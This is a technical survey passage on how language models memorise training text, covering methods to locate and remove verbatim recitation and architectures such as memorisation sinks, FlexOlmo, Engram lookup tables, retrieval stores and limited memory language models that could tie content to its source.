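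Most of these weights were in attention layers. Each of these layers runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Switching off one head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 passages extractable. This was a cruder change, since it raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, lowering the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) had earlier also singled out one attention head, in the much smaller GPT-Neo 125M.

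One study stopped recitation by changing the last layers, and another by changing the first. Both can be right, because recitation depends on a long calculation that can be disrupted at many different points. Hase and colleagues similarly found that successfully editing a fact didn't show where the model kept it. Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, since one wrong token fails the test. Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using all 64 passages together, so they did not test whether one passage could be removed while the others stayed.

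Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) that start a recitation and those that continue it. Circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, but some circuits can only continue one. The mechanisms that prevent recitation worked across different kinds of text, while those that induce it depended more on the context. This would make sense if recitations share some mechanisms but each also needs its own information.

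### Separating memorised text by the curvature of the loss

The most detailed evidence that memorised text is separable comes from researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that general skills use directions in the weights that matter for many texts, while each memorised passage relies on directions that matter for only a few.

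Averaged over a large sample of text, the loss looks flat in the directions used to recite individual memorised passages, and more curved in directions that many passages share. For one memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in the directions it relies on, because a small change there ruins the recitation. But other passages rely on other directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for 999 others, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 passages has an average of 1, ten times as high.

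To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B and fitted K-FAC, the simpler version of EK-FAC, to its feed-forward matrices. For each matrix *W*, this gives a set of input directions and a set of output directions (eigenvectors), each with a strength (eigenvalue). If *v*ⱼ is an input direction with strength *μ*ⱼ, and *u*ᵢ is an output direction with strength *λ*ᵢ, then

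*W* = sum over all *i* and *j* of *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*W v*ⱼ

curvature of component (*i*, *j*) ≈ *λ*ᵢ × *μ*ⱼ

The edit selects components in order of curvature, highest first, until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the other *C*ᵢⱼ to zero. Here is an invented example in which the chosen share is 60% and the matrix has two directions on each side, with output strengths of 3 and 1 and input strengths of 2 and 1.

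| Component | Curvature | Running share of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, input 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 50% | Kept |
| Output 1, input 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 75% | Kept |
| Output 2, input 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 92% | Removed |
| Output 2, input 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% | Removed |

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether the flat directions respond more strongly to memorised text. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

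Merullo and colleagues then applied the edit, with a share of 60%, to two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. The original model correctly supplied the last 48 tokens of 99.9% of a set of memorised passages from its training text, and the edited model did so for 3.4%. For historical quotations, where only the last eight tokens were needed, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. They had chosen the layers and the share using similar training passages, but not the quotations.

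| Ability | Share of the original score that the edited model kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged arithmetic but had little effect on some other reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a benchmark's mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the same benchmark's computer science questions hardly changed. The model recalled common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds in the test, fell by 78%.

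The model may have memorised sums and rare facts much as it memorised passages. Or it may calculate with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use, which would look equally flat on average. Merullo and colleagues leave this open. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose 20%, from 19.0 to 22.8.

BalancedSubnet, an alternative to the curvature method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, uses examples of text to forget and text to keep to learn which individual weights to switch off. When trained to forget half of the memorised passages, it also reduced recitation of the other half to 6%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. Another edit ignores curvature and removes the weakest components of the weight matrices themselves. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it did about as well as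 the curvature method, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clear advantage on quotations only in a 1-billion-parameter model. Curvature may therefore explain why the edit works without being the only way to find the weights to remove.

### Memorised passages rely on general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that a memorised passage has no weights of its own. They continued training Pythia models on either the original data (the control) or the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals (the treatment). The passages came from web content published after the original data was collected, so the control models had not been trained on them.

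Huang and colleagues first tested how a passage's opening words trigger its recitation. They replaced the hidden states of those words, one at a time, with states from unrelated text. Many later tokens stayed the same, which suggests that the model doesn't store the passage as a single unit that the opening words call up. Some of these tokens followed from grammar, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one or an object that depended on its verb. The tokens that did depend on the opening words drew on hidden states at various positions, mostly in the middle layers, and no single state controlled the whole passage.

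They then compared the two versions of a 160-million-parameter model on about 2,000 tokens from memorised passages. The control model predicted a quarter of them correctly without having seen the passages. For the rest, Huang and colleagues copied hidden states from the treated model into the control model, to find out how much of each layer's contribution depended on weights that had trained on the passage. Suppose the control model produces the right token 20% of the time without the treated model's input to a certain feed-forward step, 50% of the time with that input, and 70% of the time when it receives the treated step's output as well. Then the control model's own weights can do

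(50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 60%

of the work of that step. The real figure was above 50% in most layers, even though the control weights had never trained on the passage. It was only about 30% for a few attention and feed-forward steps in the lower layers, which probably hold more of the information particular to the passage. This fits Eichin and colleagues' finding about lower layers. But copying the states at any one layer rarely made the control model produce more than two memorised tokens in a row.

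Deletion methods that work for one prompt can therefore fail for another. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on GPT-Neo 125M with passages whose last 50 tokens the model had memorised. They varied the prompts by shifting the start or end, or by replacing words with similar ones. The table gives the average length of the longest match with the memorised text.

| Deletion method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Prompts with similar words |
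|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to make the passage less probable | 19 tokens | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The results for altered prompts are the best of about 1,000 attempts per passage, so part of the increase comes from trying more often. Still, one successful prompt is enough to show that the text is in the model. Switching off neurons was the most resistant to altered prompts, but it often made the model repeat itself. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test with shifted prompts on their own edit, and the average match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

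Whether a passage can be isolated may depend on how much it resembles other text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this by training models on simple stories. In one version, they repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times each. In the other, they did the same with 100 stories that had random tokens attached. Both also included 20,000 stories that appeared once, for a total of about 16 million tokens. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched them off. A perfect deletion would raise the loss on the repeated text without raising it on new stories.

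One method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's contribution by adding up gradients as its activation rises from zero. It removed the random strings very effectively and did little damage to the model, but it was poor at removing the ordinary stories. The other method, based on pruning, did more damage overall. With both methods, removing ordinary stories harmed the model more than removing random strings did.

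Part of the contrast comes from the way Ghosal and colleagues measured forgetting. A model that has never seen an ordinary story can still predict much of it, so forgetting the story raises the loss less than forgetting random tokens does. But this can't explain why removing ordinary stories did more damage to the model's performance on new ones. They explain the damage with a proof for a simplified linear network. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and in their setting it memorises a natural sequence by reusing the general features instead of storing the sequence separately. The proof doesn't cover a real transformer, but it suggests that ordinary training may have no tendency to keep memorised text separate from general features.

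### Why recitation is easier to remove than a passage

Merullo and colleagues' success is compatible with Huang and colleagues' scepticism because they tried to separate different things. The curvature edit removes thousands of narrow directions at once, and nobody has to know which passage uses which direction. It stops most recitations if most of them need some of those directions. To delete one passage, a developer would have to find the part of the weights that only that passage uses. That part may be small, because the model can fill in many tokens from its knowledge of language and because other passages may use some of the same weights.

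Eichin and colleagues found direct signs that a model uses a shared mechanism to recite different memorised passages. Training on one frequently repeated passage tended to move the weights in a direction that also helped with other such passages, and until about step 20,000 this effect came mostly from attention in the lower layers. Removing such a mechanism can stop the model from reciting any of the passages. The information about each passage may remain in other weights, which would explain why altered prompts or further training can make the model recite the text again.

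A developer can therefore make a standard transformer recite memorised text much less often, but the model loses some of its ability to do arithmetic and recall rare facts. If a court ordered the developer to remove one novel and nothing else, none of these methods could guarantee that result.

### Why a located passage has no label of origin

Even a perfect deletion method would not show where a passage came from. Suppose two websites publish identical copies of a poem and the developers collect one of them. The training program receives only the tokens, so using the other copy in the same place in the data would have produced the same weights.

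The source can leave a trace only if it changes the text, for example through a misprint or the name of the site at the end of the page. If the model reproduces a misprint that occurs in just one edition, an investigator has good evidence that the model learned the poem from that edition or from a copy of it. The misprint is visible in the model's output, so the investigator doesn't need to know which weights produced it.

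## Can training confine memorised text to known parts of a model?

Ordinary training lets every document change almost every weight, so nobody can tell afterwards which weights hold a particular poem. A developer could instead decide before training which weights each text may change. If only one text or collection had changed certain weights, the developer would know where that content is stored and where it came from.

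Three designs from 2025 and 2026 partly confine memorised text to known parts of a model. One sets weights aside for a repeated text so that the text can be deleted. Another sets them aside for a data owner's collection so that the owner can withdraw it, and the third does so for a short phrase to make the model more capable. We mostly have to infer whether these designs can also identify sources.

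### Reserve neurons for repeated text

Ghosal and colleagues, who found that repeated stories are hard to remove from an ordinary model, also proposed a way to keep them separate. Their memorisation sinks divide the neurons in each feed-forward layer into shared neurons, which are on for every text, and a reserve. Each text has an identifying number that turns on the same reserve neurons every time the model trains on that text. After training, the developer switches off the whole reserve.

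In the 344-million-parameter model used for most of the tests, each layer has about 2,870 shared neurons and 1,230 in reserve. Each text switches on a random 30% of the reserve, or about 370 neurons. The reserve is far too small for every text to have its own neurons, and any two texts share about 110.

The method relies on a difference between general patterns and the details of one text. Almost every text strengthens general patterns such as grammar. Only the text itself strengthens its details, and training on other texts partly overwrites them. In simplified form, Ghosal and colleagues' mathematical argument is

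memory of a text ≈ (gain per repetition × repetitions) − (loss per other text × number of other texts that use the neuron)

Suppose training repeats a story 100 times. Each repetition adds 1 to a neuron's memory of the story, and each other text that uses the neuron subtracts 0.02. If there are 4,000 other texts, a shared neuron, which all of them use, ends up with 100 − 80 = 20. A reserve neuron that only 30% of them use ends up with 100 − 24 = 76, and one that 70% use ends up with 100 − 56 = 44. This fits the experiments, in which switching on 30% of the reserve worked best and switching on 70% worked badly.

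The reserve also protects the shared neurons. Once the reserve neurons help to predict a story, the loss on it is lower, so repeating it changes all the weights less. When Ghosal and colleagues repeated one story every 40 training steps, its loss rose and fell much less with sinks than in ordinary training.

They tested the method on the repeated stories from their removal experiment. An ordinary model had a loss close to zero on these stories. A model trained with sinks, with the reserve switched off, had about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Its loss on new stories was about the same as the ordinary model's, and lower than that of a model trained without the repeated stories. It had therefore learned something general from the repeated stories without keeping most of their wording.

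The missing third is the part that leaked into the shared neurons. Suppose a model that hasn't memorised a story has a loss of 1.5 on it, meaning it typically gives the correct token a probability of 22%. At a loss of 1.0, that probability is 37%. This is much too low for the model to recite 50 tokens in a row, but the lower loss would still count as memorisation in a comparison with models trained without the story. The model could also still recite a few passages, since these losses are averages. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether determined attempts at extraction could still recover the stories.

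The larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from the web, with 5,000 repeated stories mixed in. Ordinary training made the loss on the repeated stories up to 200 times lower than on new ones. Sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the loss on new stories was at least as good as when each story appeared only once. But the models were trained on less than a hundredth of the text that Pythia's developers used, and Ghosal and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

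### What an identifier can and can't identify

In the larger tests, the program calculated each identifier from the document's tokens. Exact copies therefore switched on the same reserve neurons, but changing a single word would normally switch on different ones. This matters for texts such as software licences, which circulate in slightly different versions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated the problem by sometimes giving repeated stories a wrong identifier. The method still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but did much worse at 50%. A developer would probably have to group near-copies before training.

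Ghosal and colleagues always switched off the whole reserve, so they didn't test whether one story could be removed or whether an output could be traced to one story. Removing one story looks difficult, since each of its reserve neurons is also used for 30% of all the other texts. A developer might be able to trace a recited passage by giving it to the model, switching on the reserve neurons of each candidate document in turn, and seeing which set makes the passage most probable. This would require a separate run for every candidate, and it couldn't distinguish two websites with the same text, because identical copies have the same identifier.

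### Why masking gradients did worse

A simpler way to keep texts apart is to let each text change only certain weights. Cloud and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as gradient routing, and Ghosal and colleagues tried a version of it on the same stories. All the neurons were on for every text, but repeated stories could change only the weights of one group, and stories that appeared once could change only those of the other.

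The resulting model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model did, even with every neuron on. No neuron could learn from all the text, so patterns common to both kinds of story were harder to learn.

Switching off the neurons for repeated stories then made the model worse still, and the damage grew with the length of training. This happens because the two groups adapt to each other. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary sentence is 10, and the neurons for repeated stories contribute 2 to it. Training on that sentence can't change those neurons, so it adjusts the others until they contribute 8. Switching off the neurons for repeated stories then leaves an output of 8 instead of 10. Sinks avoid much of this problem because any given reserve neuron is off for most texts, so the shared neurons can't depend on it.

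The masking experiment used individual stories that closely resemble the rest of the training text. A developer who separated whole subjects, such as chemistry and poetry, might lose less by keeping their gradients apart.

### A separate expert for each collection

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, separate whole collections. Their model, FlexOlmo, lets organisations contribute to a language model without handing over their data, and lets users leave out any contribution later. It is a mixture of experts, a transformer in which each feed-forward layer contains several alternative networks called experts. A component called the router chooses which of them process each token. For a hidden state *x*, the layer computes

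score of expert *i* = *r*ᵢ · *x*

output = sum over the chosen experts of (weight of expert *i*) × (output of expert *i* for *x*)

where *r*ᵢ is a list of numbers that belongs to the expert, and the softmax formula turns the scores into weights.

Experts from different owners normally work poorly together, because each one changes without regard to the others. Shi and colleagues therefore start from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward networks and trains only this copy and its *r*ᵢ, while the original networks and the attention layers stay fixed. Every expert learns to work alongside the same public one. In a test with four experts, versions without this step scored 38.8 on average, while the full method scored 46.7.

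The complete model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. The researchers assembled all seven collections themselves to imitate private data.

| Test | Public model | Model trained further on that subject alone | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
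| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | – | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues put the average improvement over the public model at 41%, but the averages in the table rise by only 24%. Keeping the data apart also lowered the average score, from 51.5 for an ordinary mixture of experts trained on four collections together to 47.8 for FlexOlmo with the same data. But the ordinary model needed about twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3.

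When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. No other part of the model had trained on the news collection. This suggests a use that they don't discuss, which is testing whether an answer depended on a particular collection. In an ordinary model, this requires training again without the collection. In FlexOlmo, leaving out the expert gives the same model that the developers would have built without that collection. Comparing the model's answers with and without the expert is therefore a true contributive test, and it takes only one extra run of the model.

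One small exception is a short final step in Shi and colleagues' best results, which tunes the router for all the experts together, using public documents that resemble the owners' data. For an exact comparison, the developers would have to repeat this step without the excluded owner, or skip it. Skipping it lowers the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

The test can only show which collection affected an answer, not which document within it. If an answer changes when the news expert is missing, any article in the news collection could be responsible, or many of them together. Giving every document its own expert is infeasible, since each of the seven experts adds about 4 billion parameters and takes 50 billion tokens to train.

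The separation also applies to a collection's files, not their wording. The seven collections were meant not to overlap with each other or with the public data, but real collections often would. If a newspaper article also appears on a public website, the model may still be able to recite it without the news expert.

Owners who share an expert also expose some of the text it memorised. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the models the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained further on mathematics alone, 0.7% for FlexOlmo and 0.1% for the public model. The public model was not trained on the collection, so its 0.1% presumably came from a few predictable texts.

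### A lookup table for phrases

Engram, which DeepSeek and Peking University presented in January 2026, assigns some of a model's weights to phrases. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary transformers waste several layers recognising fixed expressions. For example, a model may need six layers to combine the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. Engram instead looks the expression up in a table of learned weights.

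At each position, the program takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It can't give every possible combination its own table row, so it uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the tokens into a row number. Different phrases can get the same row, which is called a collision. To reduce the effect of collisions, Engram uses eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with a different hash function. Here is an invented example with two small tables, in which "mod" means the remainder after division.

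| Phrase | Token numbers *a* and *b* | Row in table 1: (3*a* + *b*) mod 7 | Row in table 2: (2*a* + *b*) mod 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 8 and 5 | 1 | 10 |
| tax form | 4 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

The phrases collide in the first table but not in the second, so the two rows together still distinguish them.

The program joins the rows it has found into one list of numbers, *e*. A phrase can mean different things in different contexts, so the hidden state *h* determines how much of *e* the model uses:

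gate = *σ*(norm(*h*) · norm(*K e*) / √*d*)

addition to the hidden state = gate × *V e*

*K* and *V* are learned matrices, and *d* is the length of *h*. The function *σ* keeps the gate between 0 and 1, and the gate is close to zero if the rows don't fit the context. The original design also mixes in a little information from neighbouring positions. Training adjusts the rows by gradient descent like any other weights, and the table contains no readable text.

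Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one, a table with 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 experts its router could choose from.

| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
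| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about little-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Performance improved more on reasoning than on trivia, which fits the claim that the table frees layers for other computation. The hidden states at layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

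In *Memory Grafting*, a separate group, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), found smaller gains when they trained their own models with and without Engram and averaged the scores on nine tests. Engram raised the average from 51.95 to 52.43 at 2.8 billion parameters but lowered it from 45.62 to 45.03 at 0.92 billion. The decline came entirely from a nine-point drop on one test of yes-or-no questions, and the smaller model's average on the other eight tests rose slightly.

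### Do the tables hold the facts?

When Cheng, Tian and colleagues switched off the table in their finished model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. Yet the model with a table had scored only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA than the one without, so other weights can evidently store factual knowledge when a model is trained without a table. The model may also use the table to recognise the names in a question and then retrieve the facts about them from other weights, in which case switching off the table would lower its factual scores just as much.

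The effect is as strong in a much larger model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, studied DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 24 tables in each of two layers and also looks up sequences of four tokens. Setting the tables to zero lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, from 52.4 to about 16. The model still gave answers in the right form but named the wrong people and places.

They also found that the model relies most on the rows for rare phrases. They counted how often each row would come up in a sample of 115 million tokens. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the row for the pair of tokens ending in "The" came up about half a million times and had a gate of 0.035. The rows for the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" came up at most 15 times each and had gates of 0.20 to 0.26.

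Some of the benefit of phrase lookup does not come from stored facts. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) took six finished models, averaged each model's existing numbers for the last few tokens, and added the result to the hidden state where the two were similar. This required no training or new table. It raised the average score across ten tests by 1 to 1.7 points, but changed PopQA scores by at most 0.3 points.

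### Can a row lead to a source?

None of these papers uses Engram's tables to look for sources, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would work. The tables could help with tracing because the row numbers depend only on the text, so anyone with the model can calculate which rows it reads. The gates also show how much of them it uses. If the gate is wide open at "Pianoplayers", an investigator knows which few rows to examine.

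Every training text that contains a phrase changes the phrase's rows, and these changes add up as they do in other weights. If fifty pages mention *The Pianoplayers*, the rows don't show which of them named its author. A text search could find the same pages, so the table adds only that the model used the phrase.

Collisions add unrelated texts to the list. The tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 203 gigabytes. Each row holds 256 one-byte numbers, so if all 48 tables are the same size, each has about 16.5 million rows. The model distinguishes about 99,000 tokens for this purpose, which makes 9.8 billion possible pairs, or about 600 sharing each row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, but there are far more sequences of three and four tokens. Every training token also reads one row in each table. If the training text were as long as OLMo's, at 4.6 trillion tokens, an average row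 would be read about 280,000 times.

Cheng, Guan and colleagues avoid collisions for common phrases by giving three million frequent sequences of two to four tokens their own rows, and they use Engram's hashing for everything else. They fill these rows with hidden states from an already trained Qwen model and keep them fixed. This raised the average score of the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 52.43 to 53.86, but it makes tracing harder because the rows' content comes from a different model's training data and the new model's training text never changes it. The rare names that matter most for factual questions also don't get their own rows.

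### Which released models use such tables

Developers have adopted these tables quickly, because a large table adds many parameters but little computation. The tables make up 40% of the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's released files. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in its tables. The Qwen Team found that larger tables kept lowering the loss, while accuracy on practical tests levelled off. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) presents LongCat-Flash-Lite, in which a similar table holds 31.4 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters.

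Researchers can study phrase tables in full-sized models. Memorisation sinks exist only in small experiments. FlexOlmo is a research model, and the Allen Institute for AI has published its weights.

### Smaller units are harder to isolate

The table compares the three designs. The entries for tracing with sinks and Engram are inferences from how they work, since nobody has tested them for this purpose.

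| | Memorisation sinks | FlexOlmo | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could name | A text, together with all its exact copies | A collection | A phrase |
| What developers must label before training | Every text, with the same identifier for each copy | The collection that each document belongs to | Nothing |
| What the shared parts still learn | About a third of the memorised detail in the small test, and up to half in the larger ones | Nothing from a private collection, but any copies or quotations in the public data | An unknown amount, since all the other weights train on every text |

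FlexOlmo separates data most reliably because it trains each expert on only one private collection. Training a separate expert is practical only for large collections. Sinks can work for single texts because the texts share neurons, but this sharing also makes it hard to remove one text without affecting others. Ghosal and colleagues suggest giving all the texts from one source or on one subject the same identifier. A source with millions of documents might need a larger share of the reserved neurons. They haven't tested how well such a group would stay separate.

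Engram doesn't use labels, which makes it easy to adopt but means it keeps no information about sources. To trace a row, a developer would have to record which documents changed it. As in the single-weight example, that record wouldn't show how much of each document's effect remained after training.

FlexOlmo is the only one of these designs that could already give a publisher a reliable test of whether an answer depended on its archive. The publisher would need its own expert in the model, and the public training data would have to contain no copies of its articles. To find the article responsible, the publisher would still have to search the archive or estimate each document's influence on the expert.

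## Can facts be kept outside the weights, where their sources can be read?

FlexOlmo can link an answer only to a whole collection. Other designs try to identify single articles by moving content out of the weights into an external store (a database or index) that the model reads from while it produces text. Unlike the rows of Engram's tables, the store's entries are pieces of text that developers can read, delete and label with a source.

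### Predicting from similar passages

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model. They took an ordinary trained transformer and added a store with one entry for every token of a text collection. Each entry pairs a token with the model's hidden state just before it. To predict the next token, a program finds the stored hidden states closest to the current one (1,024 of them in the experiments). A neighbour at distance *d* counts with a strength of exp(−*d*). The program adds up the strengths for each token, scales them so that they total 100%, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

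*p*(token) = *λ* × *p*(token according to the neighbours) + (1 − *λ*) × *p*(token according to the model)

Suppose that after "Australia's capital is" a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% and "Canberra" 40%, and the search finds three neighbours.

| Stored passage | Next token | Distance | exp(−distance) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | 1 | 0.368 | 57.6% |
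| The Australian parliament sits in | Canberra | 2 | 0.135 | 21.2% |
| Australia's largest city is | Sydney | 2 | 0.135 | 21.2% |

With *λ* = 0.25, "Canberra" gets 0.25 × 78.8% + 0.75 × 40% = 49.7% and "Sydney" gets 42.8%, so the neighbours correct the answer. We can also calculate that the first passage added 14.4 percentage points to "Canberra" and the second added 5.3. The other 30 points came from the weights, and nothing shows which documents produced them.

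Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method on a model with 247 million parameters and 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The store lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although it contained only text the model had already trained on. It helped most with names, facts and near-copies of training sentences. A store can also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. But the store must hold an entry for every token, and the program has to search it for each token it predicts. At 64 bytes per compressed hidden state, a store for OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take almost 300 terabytes.

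*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that retrieves chunks of text instead of single tokens. It searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for chunks similar to the preceding text and processes them through additional attention layers. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters. We could log which chunks it retrieved, but the attention layers mix them into the hidden state, so we can't split a prediction into a simple sum of each chunk's contribution.

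Both designs allow the weights to be trained on text that is also in the store. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) instead trained models with 1.3 billion parameters only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in a separate store. A book in the store can influence a prediction only through its entries, so deleting the entries removes the book's influence. Min has since presented this separation as a way to use data more responsibly.

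Permissively licensed text covers a narrow range of writing. In one of SILO's three training sets, 86% of the text is computer code and legal documents, and the models did badly on other kinds of text. Adding a nearest-neighbour store closed 90% of the performance gap with a Pythia model of similar size, averaged over 14 kinds of text. As with FlexOlmo, quotations can bring text into the weights that was meant to stay out. For example, training on a court judgment that quotes a copyrighted song can put the lyrics in the weights.

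### Why retrieval at answer time is not enough

Chatbots that add retrieved documents to the prompt use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model's weights still store a version of the facts, so an answer may come from the weights even when the right document is in the prompt.

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) measured how often a model follows the facts in its prompt when they contradict what it has memorised. They took 400 entries from YAGO, a large database of facts, and gave each one the facts of another entry of the same type. Paris, for example, might get London's population and area. They put the altered facts in the prompt of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and asked questions about them. The model gave the altered answer 87.3% of the time. The figure was 77.8% for the most popular quarter of the entries and 89% to 93% for the other three quarters.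 In the remaining cases, the model gave either the real answer it had memorised or an answer that matched neither the real facts nor the altered ones.

Crespin and colleagues' own system, KARLA, fine-tunes the same model to request single facts from the database as it writes. It gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time and did almost as well on popular entries as on obscure ones. Part of this advantage may come from the fine-tuning, since the comparison model had only instructions in its prompt. KARLA can also mark which words came from the database. But the old facts remain in its weights, and it uses them whenever the database has no entry. To keep facts out of the weights, developers have to start before pretraining.

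### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this in May 2025. The field now calls their design a limited memory language model (LMLM). They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small sample of text. After filtering out poor annotations, they used the sample to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, and becomes an entry in a database. A marked sentence looks roughly like this:

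Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The date now appears twice, and the training loss leaves out the first copy:

loss = −(sum of log *p* over all tokens except the values returned by lookups)

The model therefore learns to write the query, but training never rewards it for predicting the result. The second copy of the date does count towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup. Suppose the model would give "August" a probability of 10% without the lookup and 99% with it. The factor 1 − *p* in the gradient then falls from 0.9 to 0.01, so this token hardly changes the weights.

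When the finished model writes a query, a program compares it with the entries in the database and inserts the value of the closest match. If no entry is close enough, the program inserts "unknown". Inexact matching helps because the model may write "date of birth" where the database has "birth date". The database holds 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs with 124 to 382 million parameters, and compared each with a standard model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. The LMLMs' perplexity was about 2 points lower on average. The table shows results from two tests of factual accuracy. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx is the percentage of unfinished factual statements that a model completes correctly.

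| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same LMLM with its database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The small LMLM nearly matches Llama 2, but Llama 2's score is low partly because it didn't do the task. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, Llama 2 responds to a request for a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura with a story about a swordsman. The LMLM's biographies are more than twice as accurate as those of the standard model of the same size, which is a fairer comparison.

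To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They adapted an existing Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to use lookups, fine-tuned it on the marked TOFU text, and then deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's behaviour on the deleted material from that of a model that had never trained on it. The deletion didn't affect the model's other abilities, but a competing method, which trains the model further to make it forget, damaged them. TOFU is an easy case, though, because its invented authors appear nowhere else, while a real person's birth date may also appear on pages where the annotator failed to mark it.

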